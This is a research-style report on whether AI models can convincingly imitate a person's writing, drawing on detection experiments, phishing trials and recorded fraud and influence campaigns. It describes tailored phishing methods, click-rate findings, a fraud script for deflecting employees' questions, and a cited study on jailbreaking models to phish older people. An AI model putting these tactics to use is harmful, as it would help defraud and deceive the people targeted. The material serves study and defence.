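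Style could mislead friends as well as help them. Of the seven interrogators who picked the model over the researcher, five said they had relied on style. At the end, the team asked all 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and six said they had suspected it. Because the question itself suggests the answer, fewer may have suspected it during the game.

The model may have overdone things partly because it mixed the different ways the man writes to different people. Early in development, when Wellyanto and colleagues gave it only his WhatsApp messages, which were mostly with family, it was polite and reserved. With only his Tinder messages, it flirted aggressively. The version that played the game drew on six platforms at once, so it could have used a joke from one friendship in a conversation with a different friend. It also mistook "ok2", Indonesian slang that he uses, for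 a typo until he explained it in a written description of his own style.

### Who noticed, and what they asked

Shi and colleagues asked participants how close they were to the person, how often they texted, how much they used AI and whether they had played a game like this before. Only texting frequency and experience with AI predicted who would judge correctly. Friends and even siblings had trouble judging correctly if they rarely texted each other. The model they faced mattered more than anything about the participants.

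That makes sense if people recognize a texting style by having read a lot of it. On this evidence, Jo, who gets the site manager's emails every day, is better placed to spot an imitation than a mother who may know far more about her daughter but knows little about how she types, because they usually talk on the phone.

Closeness made no clear difference in the Personal Imitation Game either. Among the all-human groups, the three with the strongest friendships had the most extreme results. Two guessed right every time, and the third guessed wrong every time. This could be because close friends are better both at spotting an impostor and at being one, but with ten groups it could just as well be noise.

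Interrogators' confidence was only a rough guide to whether they were right. On average, those who guessed correctly put the probability that they were right at 86%, and those who guessed wrongly put it at 72%, which is probably enough confidence for someone to act on an email.

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, asking about the present worked better than reading closely. Participants consistently identified the models when they asked about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the other person was or what was going on around them. The real friend could answer at once. A model has no information about events after its training ends unless someone connects it to a source of news, and these models had only an archive of old messages. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work because the models stayed in character, and the trick questions people had learned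 for exposing chatbots were often out of date.

This weakness comes from how the researchers set up the models, and other setups may not share it. A model with web search can look up a halftime show, and it can read recent private messages if someone gives it access. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages, as Wellyanto and colleagues report. Facts that nobody has written down, such as what the site manager said to Jo in the yard that morning, are harder to get, so a checking question works best when it asks for one.

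The live chat also favored the person asking questions, because an impostor had to answer within seconds. By email, an impostor could take an afternoon to find the answer, and Jo would have to write back to ask anything.

### Readers who know only the writing

Employees often know a chief executive mainly through messages. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) tested whether employees of Zapier, an American software company with more than 700 staff, could tell their chief executive's writing from a chatbot's. The chief executive, Wade Foster, and a chatbot trained on his emails, Slack messages and public statements both answered questions collected from 105 employees. Employees correctly identified the chatbot's answers 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

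Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025) reports that employees who had been there for three years or more were right 62% of the time, only slightly more often than newer ones, who were right 58% of the time. None of the answers struck Foster as unlike him, but he sometimes disagreed with them. He suspected that other people might not have noticed.

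Employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed the chatbot had written them, even if Foster had. The same thing happened in a second study, in which 218 people with no connection to the company read answers from corporate earnings calls. So employees who start to suspect imitation may discount the real boss's messages too.

Scholars who know an author's work well can also be fooled. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked participants to pick out Dennett's own answer to each of ten questions from among four of the model's. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing but below the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often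 than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did nearly as well, at 48%, according to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023). Picking one answer from five is harder than picking one from two, so these readers probably did better than Zapier's employees.

The public did worse than either group in a study of British television debates. For *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on the BBC program *Question Time*, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while imitating each speaker. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated how likely it was that the named speaker had given each answer. They rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers.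 The gap was large when people saw one answer at a time, and smaller when they saw both together or read a short biography of the speaker first.

Participants weren't simply believing everything, because their ratings were much lower when a real answer was attributed to a different public figure, chosen at random, than when it was attributed to the true speaker. People who said they were familiar with the speaker showed almost the same pattern as everyone else, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

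Unlike in the experiments with friends, the model in this experiment saw no sample of anyone's speech or writing, only the question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. Its answers rarely included phrases like "I think", used a wider vocabulary than the speakers did and often repeated every important word in the question. None of this made participants doubt the answers. They seem to have judged whether an answer suited the person's politics and job, and a tidy paragraph that sticks to the question suits a politician better than a transcript of them improvising on live television.

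That matters for forged quotations, because an imitation can misstate someone's views and still seem more genuine than what the person said. Participants judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer. The researchers examined 50 of those and found that 13 took a different position from the speaker's, which would be about one in eight across the whole set.

Strangers and the general public accept imitations that friends reject, so a high success rate with one audience says little about another.

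### How the experiments differ from fraud

Almost everyone in the tests with friends was on the alert. Participants in the experiment by Shi and colleagues knew that the other party might be a machine. The researcher's friends in the Personal Imitation Game knew that one of the two players was an impostor, though not that it was an AI. Wellyanto and colleagues expect imitations to pass more easily in everyday life, because people usually assume that a message comes from whoever it appears to come from. I think they are right, and Herbold and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since nobody had told their participants to look for fakes.

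Other features of the experiments made imitation easier than it would be for a criminal. The people imitated willingly provided years of messages, and the researcher also wrote an autobiography and a description of his own style. A fraudster with only a few of the site manager's emails has far less material.

The length of the conversations probably helped the friends spot the imitation. Games in the study with the researcher's friends averaged 43 messages, which gave the interrogator time to notice that the greeting "Yo bruh" was repeated too often. A single fraudulent email may use the greeting only once, which would seem normal.

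The participants were also an unusual group. Shi and colleagues mostly recruited computer science students in their early twenties who had used AI, which they argue made the test harder for the models. In the all-human games, the median age was 21.5 and 22 of the 30 players studied computer science. The 20 friends of the researcher were all men between 24 and 41. People like these text constantly and know what chatbots sound like, and both predicted success. Older people who text less would probably do worse, but none of these experiments tested them separately.

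The models the researchers identify all date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates describe systems at least two years behind the ones people use now. Wellyanto and colleagues can't rerun their system because Google has retired the model it used. None of the three teams that tested acquaintances gave the same messages to an authorship verifier, which would show whether software catches the imitations that friends miss.

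The participants also had almost nothing to lose. In the all-human games, an interrogator who guessed wrong missed out on a $5 share of the prize, and in the rounds against the model everyone got the same pay whatever they chose. Shi and colleagues got models to ask for money while impersonating someone, but no participant in any of these experiments had to decide whether to send it.

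## Phishing trials that measure whether people act

Phishing trials are closer to Jo's situation than the chat experiments are, because they measure what people do. Phishing means sending a deceptive message to obtain money, access or information. In a trial, researchers or an organization's security team send harmless phishing emails and record who opens them, clicks a link or types in a password.

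The email to Jo used the site manager's position, his writing style and a fact about her work. Spear-phishing, the usual term for a deceptive message tailored to one recipient, could include all three, but in most research it means using facts about the recipient. A fraudster has to know something about Jo to do that, and needs samples of the site manager's writing to imitate him.

*AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement of a 2026 trial by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, opens with an email that seems to come from a colleague and has "a familiar tone". In the trial, however, the personalized emails came from invented people outside the recipients' university.

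### Facts about the recipient

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and sent each of them a deceptive email. Anyone who clicked the link counted as having fallen for it. The researchers split the recruits at random into four groups of about 25:

- The control group got a reworked piece of ordinary spam, and 12% clicked.
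- Another group got an email by human experts about a research project broad enough to suit many fields, and 54% clicked.
- For a third group, software searched the web for each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email around what it found, such as recent projects and collaborators. Again 54% clicked, at a cost of about four cents per email.
- In the last group, people checked the model's emails and sometimes edited them, and 56% clicked.

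The control group clicked so much less than the other groups that chance is an unlikely explanation. The tie between the model and the experts is less certain. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with about 38% of those who received the expert email as its writers intended.

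Nobody can tell how much the personal facts contributed, because the control email also had a different story and was less persuasively written. About 40% of the people who got a model's email cited the personal details as a reason to trust it, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. Models have probably narrowed the gap since then, but the two trials used different recruits and emails.

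Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They searched the web for each employee's work address and found public information about 4,010 of them. Most of these people got an email that a small, openly available model wrote using that information. A researcher wrote to 100 of them by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The other employees got one of two generic emails, either a password request adapted from earlier training or a staff survey written by GPT-4o. As before, clicking the link counted as falling for the email.

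| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by a model | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by a model almost tripled the click rate, to 10.0% of emails sent (not delivered). This overstates the effect of tailoring, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and some of them may rarely use their work account. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups and averaged about 6%, so among similar people the tailored rate was somewhat less than twice the generic rate.

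In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, the person writing by hand did more than twice as well as the model, unlike in the trial by Heiding and colleagues. One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues deliberately used weaker models, assuming that a criminal would avoid commercial services. Their emails cost about three cents each.

More information about the recipient did not make the emails more effective. About 6% of the people with the longest public profiles clicked, compared with about 12% of the others. The researchers found that a model given a lot of material tended to paraphrase it and stray from the person's own subjects. People with a large public presence may also be warier of email.

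Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers eight model-written emails each and told them that all were simulated phishing. Participants said they would open the link in 32% of emails when the model knew only their workplace, and in 43% when it also knew their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project. But wrong details can make a message less convincing. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans, explaining, "I don't do lesson plans". The survey recorded intentions, which people may not follow in a real inbox.

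### Older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters reporters had several chatbots write phishing emails aimed at older people, then worked with Heiding to test some on older recipients, according to Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the story. The reporters produced several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal group might, according to MediaPost.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 of these emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, with each volunteer getting one to three. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link. The paper describes them as "compromised", but the link only led to a page explaining the study.

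The emails used themes meant to appeal to older people, such as free coffee at a charity event. They contained no researched facts about the recipient and did not imitate anyone the volunteers knew. Heiding and Lermen report no control group that received human-written scam emails, so the 11% can't be used to tell whether the models made the emails more effective. They also give no cost per email.

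### The sender's position

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, simulated lateral phishing at a large American university over about three months. The university's security team sent one email, apparently from an internal sender, to each of 9,129 employees. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote one email for each of three scenarios, and the researchers lightly edited the professional's versions so that the sender, subject and urgency matched. They counted clicks and how many people then entered information on the linked page.

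| Sender and request | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | Professional | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| A university office, about glasses for a solar eclipse | Professional | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| An unknown colleague, about a job | Professional | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
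| | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The model's email got significantly more clicks only in the eclipse scenario. Because each writer produced only one text, the result might reflect those two emails more than a general difference between people and models. The researchers do not report a cost per email.

The supervisor emails used the supervisor's position without imitating anyone's writing. The researchers had asked both writers for a generic message, and the text was the same whoever the supervisor was. About one recipient in nine still entered data. The sender was probably a large part of the reason, but the topic changed along with the sender, and topic alone can make a large difference. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which 37.3% clicked on a threat about their course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across eight emails.

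Bethany and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the influence of the internal address on their trust at 4.77 and that of the email's urgency at 3.43. Some had, by coincidence, discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day.

### A trial of style alone

No published trial appears to have varied the sender's style while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiment predates large language models. In *Scaling and Effectiveness of Email Masquerade Attacks* (2017), Baki, Verma and colleagues used the released emails of the American politicians Hillary Clinton and Sarah Palin to write rules for a program that generated new ones, including their abbreviations and misspellings. Participants read six real emails by each politician and then judged eight more as real or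 fake. The fake Clinton emails fooled 34% of people, and the fake Palin emails fooled 71%. The study measured only whether participants thought the emails were real, not whether they would act on them, and no group saw the same messages in a neutral style.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also shows that writing persuasively and seeming like a credible sender are separate skills. Five models wrote 17,916 emails based on people's social media posts, and the researchers graded the emails on eight criteria. Google's Gemma passed 96% of the time on persuasiveness but only 59% on sender credibility. Meta's Llama also did poorly on sender credibility, partly because it signed emails with names like "ComedyLover".

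Organizations may be reluctant to let anyone convincingly impersonate a real colleague. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that, in a trial with 14,733 employees, a company canceled a simulated email from its chief executive because it had caused confusion.

To measure the effect of style alone, a trial would have to keep the request, the sender's name, the address and the facts identical. Several hundred supervisors could agree to lend their names and past emails. For each supervisor, a model would write the same short request once in plain business English and once in the supervisor's style. The trial would randomly assign half of that supervisor's staff to each version. Having a popular or intimidating boss would then affect responses to both versions equally.

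The plain version has to be as clear and correct as the imitation, or the trial would measure the effect of good writing instead of imitation. The researchers should also have a verifier or other colleagues compare the imitations with real emails, since bad imitations would make style look unimportant. The main result would be the share of people who carry out the request in the email. It would also help to count how many contact the supervisor to check.

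The number of recipients depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If *p*₁ is the share who comply with the plain version and *p*₂ the share who comply with the imitation, each version needs about this many recipients:

n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. The baseline for the plain version is 11%, from the supervisor emails at Bethany's university. If imitation raised this to 14%, the sum in square brackets would be 0.0979 + 0.1204 = 0.2183. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.03² gives about 1,900 people per version.

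| Share who comply with the imitation | Recipients per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4,140 | 8,280 |
| 14% | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| 16% | 730 | 1,460 |
| 21% | 210 | 420 |

Three percentage points seems a plausible effect for imitating someone's writing style. Tailoring emails to facts about the recipient added four or five points among comparable people in the trial by Czybik and colleagues, but style is probably a weaker influence than a relevant topic. The university in Bethany's study had one supervisor for every six or seven employees, so at that ratio a trial with 3,800 recipients would need nearly 600 supervisors willing to be impersonated. A trial the size of Heiding's, with about 25 people in each group, could detect only a very large effect.

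### From a click to a loss

Clicks are easy to count, but they happen several steps before a victim loses anything. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, half of the people who clicked in the supervisor scenario went on to enter data, compared with fewer than a quarter in the job scenario. The supervisor emails got less than five times as many clicks as the job offers, but they led about ten times as many people to enter data.

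A scammer who has a victim's details may still get no money, because the login may be useless without a second security code or the bank may stop the payment. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a phishing click leads to a payoff, so to estimate a phisher's income they borrowed the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers. These range from 0.6% to 7.9%, with a middle value of 2.35%. If each success brings in $136, as they assumed, 1,000 of their automated emails would bring in about $440 at the lowest rate, $1,720 at the middle one and $5,780 at the highest. The number of clicks is the same in all three estimates, so the thirteenfold range comes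 entirely from the assumed rate.

Bethany and colleagues cite a measurement from real attacks, in which Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their login details and later had a fraudulent transaction. That is close to the highest of the borrowed rates, although it describes ordinary phishing sites and not carefully tailored emails.

The email to Jo had no link, so she paid without clicking anything. A useful trial of that kind of fraud would count how many staff start a payment or change an account record in a test system, and how many phone first. Totals can mislead too, because one $6,400 payment may cost more than dozens of stolen passwords.

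### Warnings, consent and filters

Researchers usually need permission to deceive people, and how they get it affects the results. Heiding and colleagues told their recruits to expect "targeted marketing emails" and asked for their affiliation and field, so an email from a stranger about their research was roughly what they had signed up for. This probably raised click rates, especially for emails that matched their work.

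The older volunteers knew they were in a study about email and got several messages within days, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more cautious. Czybik and colleagues had to announce their trial a week before it began, and the staff had instructions to delete anything suspicious. They cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had no warning clicked more often. A warning can also distort the comparison between emails, because staff who have just reviewed their training may easily spot another password request and still trust an invitation to a conference in their field.

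Bethany's university sent its emails without asking for consent or announcing the date, because it already ran phishing exercises every month. The trial's figures are probably the closest to everyday behavior, at least for a workforce with regular training.

All of these researchers had to get their emails past filters. Bethany's emails bypassed them, and Czybik and colleagues had the university put their server on an approved list. Heiding and colleagues softened the wording of their control spam until email programs accepted it, so the 12% who clicked saw a more presentable email than the original. These click rates apply to messages that reach the inbox, and a real campaign would lose some to filters. Czybik's university may have been an exception, since its filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails from the trial.

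### Whether fraud needs imitation

Ordinary fraud already works without good imitation. Bethany and colleagues cite a study by Ho and colleagues of 113 million employee emails from 92 organizations. In that study, most people who hijacked an account to attack its owner's colleagues sent generic text, and many still took over more accounts. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers put spelling errors and other warning signs into their phishing emails and got high click rates anyway. They suspected that many readers did not decide whether to click based on such clues. If one template can get data from one employee in nine, a criminal has little reason to collect writing samples from every supervisor.

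This argument is strongest for attacks on thousands of people, where a criminal can ignore everyone who finds the message odd. An impostor who writes to Jo may have only one chance, and the chat experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that people who hear from someone as often as Jo does are the most likely to notice when a message doesn't sound like that person.

Bethany's figures do not settle the question. Almost nine in ten recipients of the supervisor emails entered no data. Nearly four in ten never opened the email. Some who opened it but entered nothing may have noticed that it didn't sound like their boss, but the questionnaire went only to people who had entered data.

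Francia's participants mentioned style as often as how well a message fitted their work. One trusted an email because "it was casual, which is typical of our office", and another found one "way too white collar". But they were judging the emails against how people at their workplace write, since none of the emails claimed to come from the coworker they had named.

Imitation probably matters most when the recipient knows the sender well and the message comes from an unfamiliar address or number. At Bethany's university, the message was persuasive largely because it came from a genuine internal address, so style could add less. The text from the daughter's supposed new phone lacks that advantage. Researchers could test this by sending half of each version from the supervisor's real address and half from an unfamiliar one. To detect a three-point difference in style's effect between the two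 addresses, they would need about four times as many recipients, or roughly 15,000.

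## Recorded fraud and manipulation in real people's names

If Jo reported her $6,400 loss to the FBI, the FBI would count it as business email compromise. Her complaint would give the date, the amount and the account that received the money. AI would appear in it only if she mentioned it, and she would have no reason to, because the email sounded like the site manager and came from his address.

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Business email compromise, which includes fraud by phone and in virtual meetings as well as hijacked email accounts, cost victims $3.05 billion, more than any other crime except investment fraud.

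The 2025 report also labels complaints as "AI related", which the FBI did not do in 2023 or 2024.

| Crime type | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7.1 million (0.9%) |
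| Romance and family scams | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19.0 million (2.0%) |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. A complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" would presumably get it even if a person wrote every message. Jo's complaint would not get the label, whether or not a model wrote the messages in her case. The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints, so there may be a few more cases of business email compromise than the 135 listed.

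The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI account for a small share of all investment losses, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realize AI was involved. That may be true, but the share would also be small if most investment scammers weren't using AI.

Other official counts have similar gaps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, groups reports by the kind of scam. AARP, the American organization for older people, cites the FTC's figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams in 2025. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, has had separate categories for fake invoices and for scams in a chief executive's name. These categories show whom the criminal claimed to be, but not whether the criminal wrote like that person. Recording that would require comparing the message with the person's real writing, which the people who process complaints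 don't have.

### How much fraudulent email models write

Researchers can estimate how much malicious email is written by AI models without relying on victims. For the best-known estimate, researchers from Columbia University and Barracuda, an email security company, ran AI-text detectors on malicious emails that Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. By the final month, the detectors flagged about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise as AI-generated. The researchers checked for false alarms using emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since almost none of those could have come from a chatbot.

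If 14% of the successful fraud emails were also model-written, about 3,500 of the FBI's 24,768 complaints would involve a model, 26 times the 135 that mention AI. The comparison is rough because a filter stopped Barracuda's emails, while the FBI's worked. Still, it suggests that victims rarely know when a model wrote the email.

The 14% is also a poor guide to how much fraud imitates a particular person's writing, because most model-written fraud could be in the same bland office prose. If a criminal fine-tuned a model on the site manager's emails, the model's messages could be counted in the human-written 86%, since detectors missed almost everything written by the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on individual authors.

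### A million emails from chief executives

Microsoft (2026) reported that scammers sent more than a million emails in the names of company executives between August 3 and 5, 2026. Each email asked the accounts payable department at the executive's company to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. It contained a short note approving the "invoice below", and the executive's name appeared as the sender, in the reply address and in the signature.

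The invoice was for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company whose branding the fraudsters had copied. A forged conversation between the executive and ServiceNow's president about the purchase appeared below it. Jo's fraudster needed a real fact, the late scaffolding, to seem like an insider, but these fraudsters could make up the background because a clerk in accounts payable seldom knows what the chief executive has discussed with a supplier.

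The forgery had flaws. The forwarded messages had no dates, and some subject lines misspelled "payment". In one message, the chief executive told the supplier to send the invoice straight to accounts with "no need to copy me", yet the invoice arrived from the chief executive.

Microsoft's evidence that the campaign used AI comes mostly from the code behind the emails' layout, which contained the long explanatory comments and neatly labeled sections typical of model-written code. Microsoft also cites em dashes, a much weaker clue because many people use them. It says these signs can't establish how much of the campaign AI produced.

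The fraudsters used the executives' names and job titles but did not imitate how each one wrote. The invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same from company to company, even though the emails used the names of hundreds of different chief executives. Microsoft does not report how many companies paid.

The fraudsters may have copied an existing method. The security company Mimecast describes a similar campaign in *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads*. That campaign used invented conversations in which a senior executive approves an urgent invoice.

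### The alleged $129 million fraud

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of taking about $129 million by posing as chief executives and lawyers. Each faces seven counts, including wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States has requested their extradition. The allegations have not been tested in court, and the men are presumed innocent.

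Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes one of the opening emails, which the indictment reproduces. On October 8, 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank read a message that seemed to be from the chief executive and said, "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on". It came through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and named an outside lawyer to call.

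Prosecutors say the next step was usually a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then passed the employee to a fake lawyer, who eventually explained where to send the money. The fake lawyers generally used the names of real attorneys at large firms, so an employee who looked up the name would probably find a genuine profile.

A handwritten script allegedly kept by one of the men shows how much the fraud depended on anticipating the employee's questions. If an employee asked whether colleagues had also signed the agreement, the scripted answer was that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An employee who then asked a colleague would seem to be going behind the boss's back.

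The employee at the investment bank authorized a payment, but the back office stopped it. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million. The other alleged victims include hospital systems and a pet food company.

The AI in these accounts produced voices and images. The email could have come from any executive working on any deal, and Brinsa's account of the indictment includes no claim that the group studied a particular executive's writing. The style of the first email hardly mattered once the employee was on a call with a familiar voice.

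The case also suggests that the FBI's figures may undercount losses from fraud involving AI. If the $129 million were spread evenly over 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2025 share would be $43 million, more than the $30.3 million the FBI recorded that year for all business email compromise mentioning AI. The group may have taken less in 2025, and some of its alleged victims were outside the United States. Unless these factors explain the gap, a large part of the losses from this one alleged scheme never received the FBI's AI label.

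### Messages from senior officials

In May and December 2025, the FBI publicly warned about people posing as senior US officials. The May warning described text messages and AI-generated voice messages sent to current and former officials and their contacts. The senders built rapport, then suggested moving to another messaging platform through a link that could give them access to the victim's accounts.

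This kind of attack fits poorly into crime statistics. The FBI defines government impersonation as posing as an official to collect or extort money, but these senders wanted access. Most of the 32,424 complaints in that category probably involve people claiming to be from a tax office or the police, which depends more on claiming an official role than on imitating a specific person.

In one case from the same year, someone allegedly did copy a real person's writing. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress by text and voice message, partly through the messaging app Signal. According to the newspaper, the impostor used AI to mimic both Rubio's voice and his writing style. An official told the Associated Press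 that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

Nobody appears to have published the messages, so outsiders can't compare them with Rubio's own texts. "Writing style" could mean that the impostor gave a model samples of Rubio's messages, or that the texts sounded like a politician's. Rubio is much easier to imitate than a site manager, because a model's training data would include years of his public statements. But foreign ministers may not have known how he texts, and if so, the quality of the imitation would have mattered little to them.

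### Editors and authors

Scammers have sent writers large numbers of flattering emails in the names of editors, book clubs and other authors. Victoria Strauss tracks these emails for Writer Beware, a blog sponsored by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. In *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built*, Strauss (2026) reports that fake editors alone have more than doubled her list of impersonated people and companies within several months.

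In September 2026 a scammer wrote to an author in the name of a real HarperCollins editor but forgot to fill in the template. The email praised "[specific theme, emotional element, or standout aspect of the book]". Everything in brackets was a placeholder for facts about the recipient, and nothing in the email was there to make it sound like the editor. The scammer had also run the editor's name together with the publisher's.

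In the other email, from May, the sender pasted in the model's whole output, including its private notes. The notes rated the author as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged", placed the exchange in its third phase and listed reasons not to send a payment link yet. Strauss finds that these scams often involve long correspondence before anyone mentions money. Writing these messages used to take a scammer hours per victim, and models may help scammers most with this part.

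The psychologist Russ Poldrack had such a correspondence in October 2026, which he describes in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026). The first email came from a Gmail address in the name of David Epstein, a best-selling nonfiction writer, and praised Poldrack's book on statistics. It began "Hi, Poldrack", which struck him as odd, but he replied in case it was real. By the third email, the next day, he thought the text sounded very much like AI. He asked Epstein's office, which confirmed that Epstein had not sent the messages and that numerous other authors had received similar ones.

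Poldrack also showed the exchange to Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude noted that the first email resembled a book's back cover and that every reply followed the same pattern of flattery, agreement and a question. It also found nothing that only Epstein could have written, such as a reference to his own books or reporting. A model's opinion that another model wrote something is weak evidence, and Claude said that its points were not proof. We know from his office's denial that Epstein didn't write the emails, but that a model wrote them is still only a reasonable inference.

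Epstein's writing would have been easy to imitate, because his books and newsletters are public and fine-tuning a model on them would have been cheap. The scammer seems not to have tried, probably because Poldrack had no private correspondence with Epstein to compare the emails with.

### Forged leaks and invented journalists

Some operators want to change opinions and never ask for money. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two such campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

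A Russian influence operation worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators ran a fake research center through a made-up identity. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and who did most of their research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

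A fake leak usually relies on the authority of a real office or official, so it may be impersonation even when the people spreading it use invented names. Antoniuk doesn't say who supposedly wrote these documents. Official papers follow a house style, so a forger can imitate them with the right letterhead and stock phrases, without knowing how any one official writes.

The second campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Across the two campaigns, false stories placed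 in established outlets seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Inventing a journalist is safer for the operator than impersonating a real one, because there is nobody to phone to check and there are no earlier articles to compare. The same applies to an operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), whose operators posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States to attack a former Chinese police officer living there. They could use any persona that sounded plausible.

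An influence operation can use researchers' names and work to gain credibility without imitating their writing. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and says it is based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Researchers say the institute falsely listed them as affiliated, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The institute also took academic papers for its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

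Public comments to regulators have been faked in a similar way, and the largest known case came before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had filed about 8.5 million of them, using real people's names and addresses without their consent. One college student had filed another 7.7 million under invented names.

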